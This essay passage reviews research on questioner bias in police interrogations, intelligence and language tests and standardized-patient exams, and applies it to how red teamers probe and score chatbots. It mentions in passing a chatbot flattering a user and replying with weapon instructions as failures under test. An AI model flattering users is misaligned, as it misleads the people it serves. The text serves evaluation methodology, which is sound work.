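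In the first study of *The role of confirmation bias in suspect interviews*, people who expected a suspect to be guilty produced more questions that presumed guilt, even when they could write their own instead of choosing from a researcher's list. This may differ from the personality studies because these people had an expectation, whereas many people in the personality studies had only a hypothesis to check. *Skill in interviewing reduces confirmation bias* (Powell, Hughes-Scholes and Sharman, 2012) compared good and poor interviewers in research on child abuse interviews. The poor interviewers asked more leading questions when the researchers had biased them, while the good interviewers asked the same low proportion either way. This is encouraging for anyone who trains red teamers to estimate failure rates.

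### Interrogators who expect guilt

Police interviewers often presume that a suspect is guilty before questioning begins. *I think you did it!*, a study of how this presumption affects innocent suspects, cites an examination of 1,067 suspect interviews in the United Kingdom. In 73% of them, the interviewers were already certain of the suspect's guilt.

Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky tested the effect of such an expectation in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (2003). They divided 104 psychology students into 52 pairs, each with an interrogator and a suspect. Half the suspects were guilty of a mock theft and half were innocent. Independently of the suspects' actual guilt, they led half the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and the other half that most were innocent. This gave four combinations of belief and actual guilt, with 13 pairs in each.

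The interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They were also more likely to judge the suspect guilty. The extra pressure was greatest when the suspect was innocent, perhaps because innocent suspects gave the interrogators less of what they were looking for.

Another 78 students then listened to recordings of four interrogations, one from each combination. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect, and some heard both. They judged whether each suspect was guilty and tried to infer what the interrogator had believed at the start. The listeners found suspects more defensive, and somewhat more likely to be guilty, when the interrogator had expected guilt. They evidently did not allow enough for the effect of the interrogator's behaviour on the suspect's.

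Having a separate person score the answers therefore doesn't remove steering by the questioner. The listeners were at least as independent as the outside readers in most red-teaming exercises, yet their judgments still partly reflected what the interrogators expected. The effect was less clear, however, for judgments of guilt than for how defensive the suspects seemed. Each listener also judged several suspects, so one judgment may have anchored the next, and the experiment was not designed to measure this.

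In one of the other two studies in *The role of confirmation bias in suspect interviews*, interviewers accused 45 guilty or innocent participants of cheating on a task and asked them either neutral questions or questions that presumed guilt. The style of questioning had no detectable effect on whether people confessed. In the other study, 58 different participants listened to a selection of the recordings, and the style did affect how they rated the suspects' verbal behaviour. Steering may therefore be easier to detect in a graded impression than in a yes-or-no outcome, but the evidence on confessions is weak. If half of the 45 participants faced each style, the confession study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

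Simulated interviews about suspected child sexual abuse (CSA) provide evidence that questioners also misread the answers. *Confirmation bias in simulated CSA interviews* (Zhang, Segal and colleagues, 2022) found that interviewers who assumed beforehand that abuse had taken place were more likely to conclude that it had. They were also more confident and used more of the question types that experts advise against. Steering could explain all of this. But even with the same number of relevant details available, they were less likely to reach the correct conclusion, which is hard to explain by the questions alone. The finding is a correlation, and people who jump to an assumption may be worse at weighing evidence in general. Still, a second scorer without the assumption could correct this kind of error.

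### What the second scorer should see

A second scorer who reads the questions as well as the answers might be able to detect steering. The judges in Snyder and Swann's experiment heard only the answers, so they could not know that someone had been asked about parties and not about quiet evenings. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020), in *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?*, applied the same reasoning to confessions, predicting that observers who heard only a confession would lean further toward guilt than observers who also learned how the interrogator had obtained it.

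In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. The juries saw four of the confessions, which were vivid and detailed, on videotape, but not the 14 to 30 hours of interrogation that came first. A court threw out the convictions in 2002, after another man confessed and DNA evidence supported his confession. Kassin (2006), in *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations*, admits that he was fooled by the tapes too. A red-teaming log that begins with the successful prompt also leaves out what came before.

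But questions can mislead a reader too. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that people who overhear a leading question assume the questioner had some reason to ask it, and so treat the question itself as evidence about the person answering. If Joan asked a chatbot why it had been so dishonest in its last reply, a second scorer might assume that it had been dishonest. Showing the second scorer the whole transcript therefore exposes them to the prober's opinion.

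Hiding the prompts rarely works, because a scorer can't tell whether "Great idea!" is flattery without knowing what the idea was. But a scorer who sees the prompts can seldom be completely blind to the tester's expectation. Organisers can conceal Joan's prediction and her scores, but her bakery prompt makes it fairly obvious that she is testing for flattery. Mixing her transcripts with others that have similar prompts, but whose testers expected blunt criticism, would partly help. The scorer could still guess what the test was about, but not which result a particular tester expected.

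### Reading an answer while planning the next question

Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, found that distracted people often fail to allow for relevant facts, even when they remember them perfectly well. Someone who scores a model's answers to her own prompts may likewise fail to allow for the prompts' influence, even though she knows what she wrote.

In the first experiment, 47 women watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. For those five clips, half the viewers saw subtitles that gave embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies, and the other half saw subtitles that gave harmless ones, such as world travel. Anyone might look anxious while discussing sexual fantasies with a stranger, so the first group had less reason to conclude that she was an anxious person. Viewers who had no other task made this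 allowance. They rated her general anxiety at 7.79 on a 13-point scale if the topics were embarrassing and 10.31 if they were harmless.

The other viewers had to memorise the topics while they watched. They later remembered more of them than the undistracted viewers did, but hardly used them when rating the woman. Their ratings were 8.88 and 9.28, a gap of 0.40 points, compared with 2.52 for the undistracted viewers. Among those who saw the embarrassing topics, viewers who remembered more topics also rated the woman as more anxious.

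The second experiment is closer to a conversation. Students listened to a man read a speech for or against abortion and tried to work out his real opinion. They knew that the experimenter had told him which side to take, so the speech was poor evidence of what he thought. Some students also expected to write and deliver their own speech afterward. The researchers dropped 16 students who suspected a trick, which left 47. Students who only had to listen still placed the speaker's opinion 3.3 points further toward legal abortion, on a 13-point scale, when he read the speech in favour than when he read the one against. Among those who expected to speak, the gap was 6.4 points, and they were just as certain of their answers.

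The distracted people did not question anyone in either experiment. Gilbert and colleagues deliberately avoided live conversations because someone who talks to another person also becomes more involved and may care more about the outcome, which could have caused any difference. Someone other than the distracted people also imposed the constraints. An earlier paper by Gilbert and Edward Jones dealt with constraints that the perceiver imposes, and Gilbert and colleagues cite it for another possibility, that people in conversation don't notice the constraint at all.

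The mental load probably matters less when Joan scores the bakery reply than when she draws a conclusion from it. She can see that the reply contains a compliment however busy she is, but she may fail to allow for her own wording when she decides whether the chatbot is a flatterer. Because she is typing, she can also pause between messages for longer than she could in a spoken conversation. She could finish all five exchanges before scoring any of them, which would relieve the mental load, though she would still have her original expectation.

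### Does asking the questions improve judgment?

A reasonable argument for letting the prober score is that she can follow up an evasive answer, try another approach and notice when something doesn't fit. If this gives her a better understanding of the target, having someone else score could replace a slightly biased judgment with an uninformed one.

Kassin reports that research does not support the idea that professionals detect lies better when they conduct interviews themselves than when they watch other people's. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals who try to tell truth from lies are usually right between 45% and 60% of the time. Their average is 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

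Christian Meissner and Kassin showed videotaped denials to police investigators and students. The investigators were no better than chance and tended to call people liars, but they were significantly more confident than the students. Those with more experience or special training showed a stronger tendency to call people liars and were no more accurate. A red teamer's confidence in their own scores is therefore a poor reason to treat those scores as final.

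Lie detection may be an unfair test of the questioner's advantage, because asking questions can't help much if suspects behave much the same whether they lie or tell the truth. Checking a chatbot's reply is often easier, particularly for someone who knows, as Joan does, what is missing from the bakery plan. When a good follow-up question exposes a mistake, everyone who reads the transcript can see it. A separate scorer misses only the private knowledge that the prober doesn't write down. Skill at asking questions is therefore a reason to choose a good prober, but a much weaker reason to let the prober score.

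### From suspects to chatbots

The comparison between interrogation and red teaming is limited because a confession is evidence about an earlier event, and pressure can make that evidence worthless. When a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon, the reply is itself the failure, even if the prober pushed for an hour to get it. The experiments above therefore give reason for caution about failure rates, but not about individual failures that probers find.

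The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to chatbots either. Snyder and Swann's judges heard recordings, and some of the largest differences they reported were in poise and confidence, which people convey partly by tone of voice but a text chatbot can convey only in words. However, a chatbot's answers may be easier to influence. The style of questioning made no detectable difference to how many people confessed to cheating, while a stated preference in the prompt changed many of the answers in Parikh's study.

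Chatbots also make steering much easier to investigate. A tester can start a new conversation with neutral questions and repeat this hundreds of times, whereas an interrogator can't erase a suspect's memory and begin again. If Joan's proud baker gets flattery in 55% of conversations and the same plan without the pride gets it in 40%, her wording accounts for 15 percentage points. This works best for single prompts. In a long conversation, later messages depend on earlier replies, so if the tester changes the first message, the rest may not make sense.

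An organiser can measure how much testers' expectations matter, as opposed to a particular wording, by copying the design that Kassin and colleagues used. The organiser tells a random half of the testers that the chatbot tends to flatter, and tells the other half that it tends to be blunt. All the testers test the same chatbot and score their own transcripts. Scorers who don't know what anyone was told then score all the transcripts again. Suppose the testers who expected flattery report it in 60% of replies and the others in 40%, while the blind scorers find it in 52% and 40%. The blind scorers' 12-point difference is in the transcripts and comes from steering. The other 8 points of the testers' 20-point difference come from their scoring.

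The blind scorers can also get the 12 points wrong, for example if leading prompts influence how they read the replies. The experiment also needs many testers, because the expectations are the testers' own, and a thousand transcripts from one tester are still a sample of one. The organiser would need about 64 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation between testers. Snyder and Swann had 20. These numbers would be easier to reach with AI models as the probers, but 64 runs of one model might all share the same tendencies.

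## Examiners who ask and mark in intelligence and language tests

Most of the questioners in the psychology experiments were students with no training and no marking guide. Professional examiners have both, and in intelligence tests and speaking tests the same examiner has often asked the questions and marked the answers. These tests are therefore a better guide to what happens when careful people do both jobs. For some of them, testing bodies also record the interviews and have other examiners mark them again.

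### Asking and marking in an intelligence test

Psychologists give the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) to one child at a time. They read out the questions, write down the answers and score them. In the Vocabulary part, the child explains what words mean, and a good definition earns more points than a vague one. When an answer is unclear, the psychologist can ask the child to say more.

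Suppose a child says that a thief is "a bad man". An examiner who likes the child asks for more, hears "who steals things" and gives full credit. Another examiner moves on and gives no credit. A second marker would agree with both scores, because the follow-up question steered the child to a fuller answer. If the first examiner had instead given "a bad man" an undeserved point, a second marker could remove it.

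Examiners can make marking errors even when they haven't asked the questions or met the child. In *Conditional error variance in the WISC-IV*, graduate students in clinical psychology only marked sets of invented Vocabulary answers. The correct scores were 4, 10 or 16, on a scale where 10 is average and about 95% of children fall between 4 and 16. The students made more errors on the low and high sets than on the average one.

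Some marking errors depend on who is answering. In *Examiner Bias and Intelligence Test Scoring*, Peyser found that examiners' scores varied more widely when a speech impairment affected the answers. Some examiners seemed to mark these answers down and others to compensate for the impairment, and experience did not make the scoring more consistent. Such errors may average out over many children, but a child with a harsh examiner still gets too low a score.

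A good impression of the child can also raise the marks. Kirchner (1979), in *Children's Test Behavior and Examiner Bias on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale*, kept behaviour during the test the same for bright and average children. Examiners still gave the bright children more credit for their answers, and even saw their behaviour more favourably. The examiners seem to have been confirming their own impressions. A second marker might not correct this, because anyone who reads a page of good answers will form the same impression of the child. Marking one question at a time across all the children would probably help more.

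Gillingham gave examiners different expectations about the children they would test. The examiners both asked the questions and marked the answers. The expectations had no significant effect on the WISC scores, perhaps because the test is structured and factual and the examiners were fairly well trained. But Gillingham also suspected that the examiners had not kept the expectations in mind, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of expectations.

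### How much of an IQ score comes from the assessor?

In 2014 McDermott, Watkins and Rhoad asked "Whose IQ is it?", because a child's score may partly reflect the person who gave the test. Chen, Pan and Zhu responded in *It is the examinee's IQ*, using 2,200 records from the publisher's norming sample for the fourth edition of the WISC. They estimated that between 1% and 5% of the variation in overall IQ and almost every other score was between assessors. For the Comprehension part, it was 10%.

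IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so assessors' effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points if assessors account for 1% of the variance, and about 3.4 points if they account for 5%. Both are small compared with the differences between children, but 3.4 points could matter to a child close to a cut-off for special schooling.

The true figure could be higher. The children were not assigned to assessors at random, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, parents' education and some intellectual abilities. If the same assessors had measured those abilities, a lenient assessor would have inflated those scores too, and the adjustment would have removed some of the leniency that the study was meant to measure. Assessors who collect data for a publisher's norms may also follow the manual more closely than a busy school psychologist.

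Each assessor both asked the questions and scored the answers, so the percentages also combine the effects of asking and scoring. The study is good evidence that it usually doesn't matter much which trained assessor a child gets. But it can't detect a bias that all the assessors share, such as being too generous to the children they question.

### One candidate, two interviewers

A foreign-language interview gives the examiner more discretion than the WISC does. A helpful interviewer may rephrase a question or follow up on something the candidate said, so the candidate has more to talk about.

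Brown (2003) studied one candidate who took the speaking test of IELTS, the International English Language Testing System, with two interviewers whose styles differed. *What kind of interaction receives high and low ratings* recounts that four raters judged the candidate's ability differently in the two interviews. The interviewers were not among the raters, so their own marking can't explain the difference. The interviewers' styles are the obvious explanation, but with only one candidate it is hard to rule out an ordinary good or bad day. Other research on IELTS also found that the choice of interviewer affected candidates' marks. IELTS now has a script, called an interlocutor frame, that makes interviewers' contributions more alike.

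Using a script reduces the differences between interviews, but using a separate marker does not. In *The effect of interlocutor and assessment mode variables in overseas assessments*, McNamara and Lumley studied a test in which native speakers abroad conducted the interviews and a small team of trained raters marked the audio recordings centrally. A rater who hears a clumsy interviewer has to guess how well the candidate would have done with a better one. If the interviewer lowered the candidate's performance by half a band, the mark will be half a band too low if the rater adds nothing and half a band too high if the rater adds a full band.

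### Three ways to mark an interview

According to IDP, one of the organisations that run IELTS, a single examiner conducts the interview and marks it for fluency and coherence, vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. IDP's *Understanding IELTS examiners and how they score tests* lists regular monitoring and recertification every two years among its safeguards. IELTS also records every interview, so another examiner can mark it later.

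IELTS's *Test statistics* gives a reliability of 0.90 for Speaking, based on comparing original marks from 2024–2025 with second marks for "jagged" performances, those with uneven scores. The reliability would probably be just as high if every examiner added half a band to the marks of the candidates they interviewed.

Cambridge English has two examiners at its general exams. One conducts the interview while the other, the assessor, listens in silence. According to the exam centre Swiss Exams, the interviewer gives one mark for global achievement and the assessor marks the other criteria, which Cambridge English's *C2 Proficiency* (2022) lists as grammar, vocabulary, discourse management, pronunciation and interactive communication. This limits the interviewer's influence, but no second examiner gives a global mark to compare with the interviewer's.

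The American language-teaching organisation ACTFL has a second person rate the whole interview. It requires two blind ratings before issuing an official result (ACTFL, 2024), which presumably means that the second rater does not see the first rating, though that rater still hears the interviewer's questions. ACTFL also arbitrates ratings, according to its *Quality Control & Assurance*. But it lets certified testers give "advisory" ratings on their own at the school or university where they work. ACTFL does not validate these ratings, although an institution can use them to place students in courses or even as an exit requirement.

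| Test | Who marks | What checks the interviewer's mark |
|---|---|---|
| IELTS | The interviewer | Monitoring, and second marks for some recordings |
| Cambridge general exams | The interviewer (global mark) and a silent assessor (other criteria) | The assessor's marks, but on different criteria |
| ACTFL official interview | The interviewer and a second rater | A blind rating of the same interview on the same scale |
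| ACTFL advisory interview | The interviewer | Nothing, unless the institution sends it to ACTFL for a second rating |

Of the three main arrangements, ACTFL's official interview protects best against an interviewer who misreads the answers. None of them does much about steering, because the candidate has only one interview. An interviewer who underestimates a candidate early may ask only easy questions, and a second rater can't credit harder answers the candidate never had a chance to give.

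Cambridge also requires the combined role in some exams. In school language exams, Cambridge International's *Who should conduct and mark the Speaking test* requires the person who conducts the test to mark it live, not from a recording. Ideally this person is a teacher at the school, who may know the pupils and have firm expectations of them. According to Cambridge International's *Internally assessed speaking tests*, the school then sends its marks and a sample of the tests to Cambridge for external moderation. Moderators should be able to tell from the sample if the teacher was generous to everyone, but they are much less likely to notice if the teacher favoured two or three pupils.

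### Live marks and marks from recordings

*An investigation into double-marking methods* (Nakatsuhara, Inoue and Taylor, 2017), which the IELTS partners funded, has the most useful numbers on second marking. Three trained examiners each interviewed 12 students at a British university under conditions close to those of the real test, and marked them live. Four examiners marked the audio recordings and four marked the video, and each recording received two marks. There were six examiners in all, because some did more than one of these jobs. The researchers used a many-facet Rasch model to adjust for how severely each examiner marked.

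On IELTS's nine-band scale, the adjusted averages were 5.22 for live marks, 5.16 for video and 4.81 for audio. Most of the 0.41-band gap between live and audio marks was due to the missing picture, since the video marks were only 0.06 bands below the live marks even though they came mostly from people who had not conducted the interviews. Someone who compared only the live and audio marks might have attributed the whole gap to interviewers favouring their own candidates.

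The examiners' comments suggest that the picture mattered because it let them see whether a candidate had paused to think of an idea or to search for a word, and see gestures that filled the gaps. One examiner thought the same candidate deserved an 8 on video and a 6 on audio. Conlan and two colleagues had found something similar in 1994, when examiners marked 27 interviews live and again from audio. In 10 of them, the audio mark was a full band lower. The same examiners gave both marks, so a change of marker can't explain the drop.

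Audio marks can nevertheless be more consistent. In a study by Styles (1993) of an older version of the IELTS test, examiners agreed more closely with each other, and with their own earlier marks, when they marked from audio than from video. This is weak evidence, because the groups of candidates may have differed in ability. But it makes sense, because markers with less information have less to disagree about. A testing body that chose its method by agreement alone might choose audio marking, even though it puts candidates almost half a band too low.

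The 0.06-band gap between live and video marks is the closest measure in these tests of the combined role's effect. Judging by the study's standard errors, the true gap for these examiners could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.15 bands. This gap is small compared with the ordinary differences between examiners. The six examiners' adjusted averages ranged from 4.79 for the harshest to 5.37 for the most lenient, a difference of 0.58 bands.

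Fluency was an exception, with live marks averaging 5.32 and video marks 5.06. On the other three criteria, the live and video averages differed by no more than 0.04. Perhaps an interviewer hears a pause as a normal part of conversation, or is busy preparing the next question and doesn't notice it. Interviewers may also be reluctant to penalise a silence that their own question caused.

Some evidence suggests that divided attention played a part. The examiners wrote short reasons for their marks, and the researchers scored these from 1 for purely negative to 3 for purely positive. After adjustment for the examiners' habits, comments on grammar averaged 2.05 in live tests and 1.72 on video, and comments on fluency averaged 2.07 and 1.81. The averages for vocabulary were almost equal. Nakatsuhara and colleagues suggest that examiners noticed more faults in the recordings because they had more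 time and did not also have to run the interview. One examiner doubted that she had much attention left for gestures during live tests.

But the extra faults hardly lowered the marks, except those for fluency. An overloaded examiner may therefore give a reasonable mark while missing many of the reasons for it. That would matter more when examiners count individual faults than when they give an overall impression.

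Examiners were sometimes wrong about their own biases. One suspected that video made her harsher on weak candidates and more generous to strong ones, but the researchers found no such pattern when they compared marks for weaker and stronger candidates across the whole study. After adjusting for each examiner's general severity, the researchers found that one gave lower marks from video than expected and another gave higher ones. An average over six examiners can easily hide such differences.

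### Isolating the combined role

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of having the same person ask and mark. The work on invented answers, speech impairments and bright children is about how people mark, and Brown's two interviews are about how people ask. The work on WISC assessors covers both, but it shows only that assessors differ.

The live and video marks come closer, because they are on the same scale and the markers had nearly the same evidence. But every live mark came from the interviewer, so the effect of being in the room can't be separated from the effect of conducting the interview. A warm atmosphere in the room could have raised the live marks while the strain of interviewing lowered them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. One examiner marked recordings of some of her own interviews, but a swap needs at least two examiners who do this.

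A silent assessor would solve the problem, because the assessor is also in the room but doesn't ask the questions. Suppose that the interviewer and the assessor both gave a global mark, without seeing each other's. For an interview by examiner i with examiner j as assessor, the expected gap between their marks is

interviewer's mark − assessor's mark = Sᵢ + d − Sⱼ

where S is again each examiner's general generosity, and d is what examiners add to the marks of candidates they interview themselves. If every examiner conducts as many interviews as they assess, each person's S appears as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign. The S terms cancel in the average over all the interviews, and what remains is d. Cambridge's examiners already train for both roles, so a trial would only require the assessor to give one extra mark.

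ACTFL may be able to estimate d from its own records, without a trial. Its two raters use the same scale, and its 2009 manual for testers describes people who both conduct interviews and give second ratings. If they still do, the estimate would have to allow for testers who do more of one job than the other. Some of the interviews that ACTFL uses to certify testers take place by phone. Neither rater sees the candidate in these, so the lack of a picture, which lowered the IELTS audio marks, would not affect the comparison. ACTFL's raters agree very closely across 19 languages, which suggests that d is small, but this doesn't show whether the interviewer usually gives the higher rating when the two disagree.

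## Standardized patients who play the case and fill in the score sheet

Language examiners speak as themselves, but in many medical exams the person answering the candidate's questions is playing a patient. The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced these actors in the 1960s. As Newlin-Canzone (2011) recounts in *The Effect of improvisations and Observations on Standardized Patient Encounters*, a student had been rude to a real patient during an exam, and the patient faked neurological symptoms to confuse him or her. Barrows realised that healthy people could learn to fake symptoms too, and coached a woman who worked as a model to play a patient with paraplegia. This first standardized patient also told him how well each student had examined her.

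### Performing a case and scoring it

Patients start with a case description someone else has written. At Eastern Virginia Medical School, where Newlin-Canzone tested standardized patients, the description includes an opening sentence to say word for word, the order in which to raise topics, and details of the character's symptoms, past illnesses and family. The patient learns the case and discusses with a trainer how to play it. Candidates still ask about things it doesn't cover, such as what the patient has eaten today, and the patient has to make up an answer that suits the character.

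After the candidate leaves, the patient fills in a score sheet from memory. The sheet may be a checklist of things the candidate should have said or done, or a set of ratings. The school's own rating scale has 27 items, each scored from 1 to 5, for skills such as showing empathy and organising the interview.

A standardized patient who fills in the score sheet does much the same job as a red teamer who also scores. Both take part in a conversation, think about what to say next while the other party is responding, and then judge the responses. But the patient did not write the script and has no reason to want the student to fail. In *‘Why didn’t they see my scars?’*, standardized patients describe rules against improvising or revealing too much, which they accept because they want every student to have the same chance of passing. So research on standardized patients can show how well people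 score a conversation they also had to keep going, but not how much a wish to find failures distorts a tester's scores.

### Noticing less while acting

Newlin-Canzone's main experiment compared acting with watching. Twenty standardized patients each acted in two encounters of about five minutes and watched recordings of two others, in which somebody else played the patient. A 22-year-old colleague played the medical student, following a script that told him when to cross his arms, rub his mouth or shake his foot. In half the encounters, he also asked questions that the case description didn't answer. After each encounter, the patients marked on a list which behaviours they had noticed and rated the student's communication.

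They noticed 54% of the behaviours when they watched and 24% when they acted. Out of twenty gestures, that is about eleven against five.

People who are only watching might tick more boxes. This seems to have happened in Newlin-Canzone's other experiment, in which 36 undergraduates played job applicants and assessed the interviewer. They noticed 45% of her behaviours when they watched and 27% when they took part, but watching also raised their wrong reports from 2.5 to 4.9 per interview. The standardized patients' wrong reports differed by only about one between acting and watching, too few to explain a gap of six correct reports.

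The patients noticed only slightly fewer of the behaviours in encounters with unexpected questions (36%) than in the others (42%). These averages include the recordings, where the people scoring didn't have to improvise, so some of the difference may come from the scenes themselves. However, patients who were acting missed nearly everything the student did, including crossing his arms, while they were making up an answer, which a red teamer does for much of the conversation.

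The twenty patients had each performed between 60 and 1,728 encounters. Those with more experience reported a much lower workload when they acted without improvising (a correlation of −0.65), but experience had almost no correlation with how many behaviours they noticed (0.09). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a tester who finds it easy to probe and score a model at the same time may miss as much as one who finds it hard.

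Drawing on the published version of the experiment, Blohowiak (2013), in *SSH Article Summary*, advises patients to prepare a wide range of stock answers, so that they seldom have to invent one, and to practise watching for particular behaviours. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment tested neither.

Standardized patients have to remember the encounter as well as act in it, and both make scoring harder. Turner, Scerbo and colleagues (2016), in *Standardized Patient Encounters Periodic Versus Postencounter Evaluation of Nontechnical Clinical Performance*, asked 49 standardized patients to watch a recorded consultation of about 20 minutes. Roughly half scored it in three stages, with a pause after each, and the rest scored it all at the end, with the same total time for scoring. Those who paused noticed more of the physician's nonverbal behaviour throughout and more of what the physician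 said in the middle part. They also made fewer false reports about what the physician had said in the first part. Nobody was acting, so the delay alone must have made the other group less accurate.

A red teamer who works in text can avoid most of these problems. A gesture is over in a second or two, whereas Joan can reread the bakery reply as often as she likes, so the 24% figure is far too pessimistic for her. But if she scores a long conversation from memory after it ends, she is in much the same position as the people who scored Turner's recording at the end.

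### From missed details to scores

Someone who misses half the details may still give a fair overall score, as the IELTS examiners' live marks suggest. Newlin-Canzone's experiment also found no statistically significant difference in ratings between acting and watching.

That result is only weakly reassuring. Newlin-Canzone's analysis implies that the two sets of ratings differed by about 1.7 points on a scale from 6 to 30, but with only twenty patients, the true difference could be anything from zero to nearly 4 points. The patients' ratings were also poor measures of the student's skill, since they did not correlate significantly with an expert's ratings of the same recordings (−0.19). The student was following a script, so he couldn't respond properly when a patient mentioned another health problem. Some raters may have marked him down for this while others made allowances.

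Taking part in the interview raised the undergraduates' ratings. On a scale from 9 to 45, they gave the interviewer an average of 25.5 when she had interviewed them and 22.1 when they watched her interview someone else. Newlin-Canzone calls the higher ratings less accurate, but the expert rated only the recordings, so the study had no reference score for the live interviews.

These comparisons come close to measuring an own-probe difference. The same people rated a scripted performer in their own encounters and in other people's, so their general severity cancels out. For the undergraduates, the remaining difference is about 0.4 points per item on a five-point scale. It combines the effects of having taken part and of seeing someone in person rather than on a screen.

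In *Perspective matters*, Prediger and Harendza (2021) had eight standardized patients in Hamburg score only their own encounters. The patients saw 52 medical students in 208 consultations and rated each student immediately afterwards. Four months later, they watched the videos and rated the same consultations again. The later ratings were higher on seven of the eight items. On five-point scales, the average rose by 2.4 points for using plain language and by 1.7 for listening.

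Prediger and Harendza think that playing someone who is angry or in pain makes a patient judge the student more harshly, and they consider the immediate ratings more authentic for that reason. Two of the patients, one playing an angry man and the other a woman under stress at work, gave lower immediate ratings on every item. But the rise in ratings for plain language was largest for a patient who played a talkative, cooperative character and smallest for one whose character was afraid of cancer. If emotion were the main cause, one would expect the opposite.

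A rise of 2.4 points is also suspiciously large on a scale that spans only 4. The patients may have understood the item differently in the second round, perhaps because a written briefing beforehand told them to ignore medical issues. They could also have become more lenient overall during the four months between rounds. The study can't rule out either explanation, because every patient scored live first and from video second.

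So taking part in the conversation seems to have raised the ratings in one experiment and lowered them in another, while the IELTS examiners' live and video marks were nearly equal. An organiser who knows only that a tester took part can't tell which way to correct the score.

### How far examiners disagree when none of them is acting

Examiners who only watch also disagree with each other, so any gap between patients' and physicians' scores has to be compared with that disagreement. Schleicher, Leitner and colleagues (2017), in *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam*, sent one reference examiner to five German medical schools, where 540 students each examined the knee or shoulder of a standardized patient. The patients did not score the students. The reference examiner marked every student alongside a local examiner, and they were not allowed to discuss their marks.

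On the checklist for knowledge and technique, the local examiners were more generous than the reference examiner at every school that could be compared. At one school, the two examiners' average marks for the shoulder exam differed by as much as 10–15%, although both had watched the same performances. The reference examiner had more training in this kind of exam, which may have made him stricter. The local examiners may also have been used to their own school's standards.

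Schleicher and colleagues also report very low agreement, with Kendall's W between 0.16 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These values are hard to interpret because W would be about 0.5 if two examiners ranked the students at random. Lower values would mean that the examiners tended to rank students in opposite orders, which seems unlikely, so the differences in average marks are more reliable evidence.

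Schleicher and colleagues cite a study of another exam in which McManus and colleagues attributed 12% of the systematic variation in marks to differences between examiners and 87% to differences between candidates.

Scripted candidates let researchers check examiners against a known standard. In *Standardized examinees*, actors gave either an excellent or a borderline performance. The examiners always recognised the excellent one, but they marked the borderline one as borderline only six times and otherwise as poor. So examiners can be too harsh even when they don't play the patient. The examiners also tried to push the actors to go beyond the scripted answers, so someone who is only there to score can steer a performance too.

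### Patients' scores beside other people's

Several studies compare standardized patients' scores with those of physicians or other observers. *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* (Yousuf and Yousuf, 2019) reports the largest gap, in a study of 32 obstetrics and gynaecology trainees in Karachi. A patient, a specialist and a physician or educator from another field scored each trainee's communication at six stations. *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues, 2006) compares patients' and physicians' scores for 52 medical students in Calgary, but the two groups scored different stations.

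In *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, Wollney, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) had two outside observers score videos of 93 first-year doctors in Florida, after the patients had scored the same encounters from memory. In *Investigating the Use of Simulated Patient Ratings in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations*, Mahmoud (2024) had physicians and patients in Riyadh rate 72 students at the same stations. Zhu et al. (2023) compared the two kinds of scorer for 146 dental residents in Nanjing.

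| Study | Patients' average | Other scorers' average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousuf and Yousuf | 65.2 | 49.2 (specialists), 53.7 (other faculty) | Correlations of 0.84 and 0.85 |
| McLaughlin and colleagues | 90.4% | 82.2% (physicians, at other stations) | Correlation of 0.4 |
| Wollney and colleagues, 15 items of advice | 61% | 46% (observers, from video) | No overall figure |
| Mahmoud | 77.7% | 77.0% (physicians) | Correlation of 0.53 |
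| Zhu et al. | 90.5 | 91.5 (dental examiners) | Intraclass correlation of 0.72 |

The patients were much more generous than the other raters in three of these studies and about as strict in two. In two Canadian studies at national exams, with 60 and then 275 candidates, patients gave lower ratings than physicians on the skills both judged. The candidates didn't know that the patients were scoring them. The patients' ratings also didn't count, and perhaps it was easier for them to be strict because nobody could fail as a result.

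Training may be one reason the Nanjing scores were so close. The patients and the examiners watched the previous year's exam on video, practised scoring, and then scored eight mock candidates together. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and with averages above 90 out of 100, the scores had little room to differ.

### Leniency in general, or only toward one's own encounters?

The averages in the table can't separate general leniency from an own-probe difference, because every patient scored only encounters in which they had acted.

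In Karachi, the patients gave far higher scores than the specialists did, but the correlation of 0.84 means they mostly agreed about which trainees were better. This looks like general leniency, though medical knowledge probably accounts for some of the gap. The specialists were 4.5 points stricter than faculty from other fields, although neither group was acting. The patients scored trainees another 11.5 points higher than those other faculty did, but they differed from them both in medical training and in having taken part.

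The gap may also have come mainly from a few patients. The patients' averages ranged from 51 to 79, while the specialists' ranged from 45 to 56. If these are averages for the six stations, as seems likely, at least one patient was about as strict as a typical specialist and another was far more generous. With one patient at each station, the average gap of 16 points rests on only six patients, and a different six could easily have produced a gap of 8 or 24 points.

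Some standardized patients score more harshly than others. *Detection of Biased Rating of Medical Students by Standardized Patients* (Manciu, Trevino and colleagues, 2017) compared pairs of ratings from 13 standardized patients. The usual measure of agreement showed no significant differences between them. But when the researchers counted how often each patient gave the higher or lower score of a pair, they found a few who were consistently stricter than their colleagues. The usual measure had missed this because it doesn't distinguish between disagreements in opposite directions. Only six students took part, so the finding is better evidence for the method than for how common harsh patients are.

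Working as a standardized patient does not seem to make people lenient either. Dickter, Stielstra and Lineberry (2015) compared six observers who were standardized patients with six who were not, after both groups had the same kind of rater training. According to Wollney and colleagues, the standardized patients were stricter. If so, the generosity of the patients in Florida and Karachi probably came more from those individuals, or from what they had to do on the day, than from the profession.

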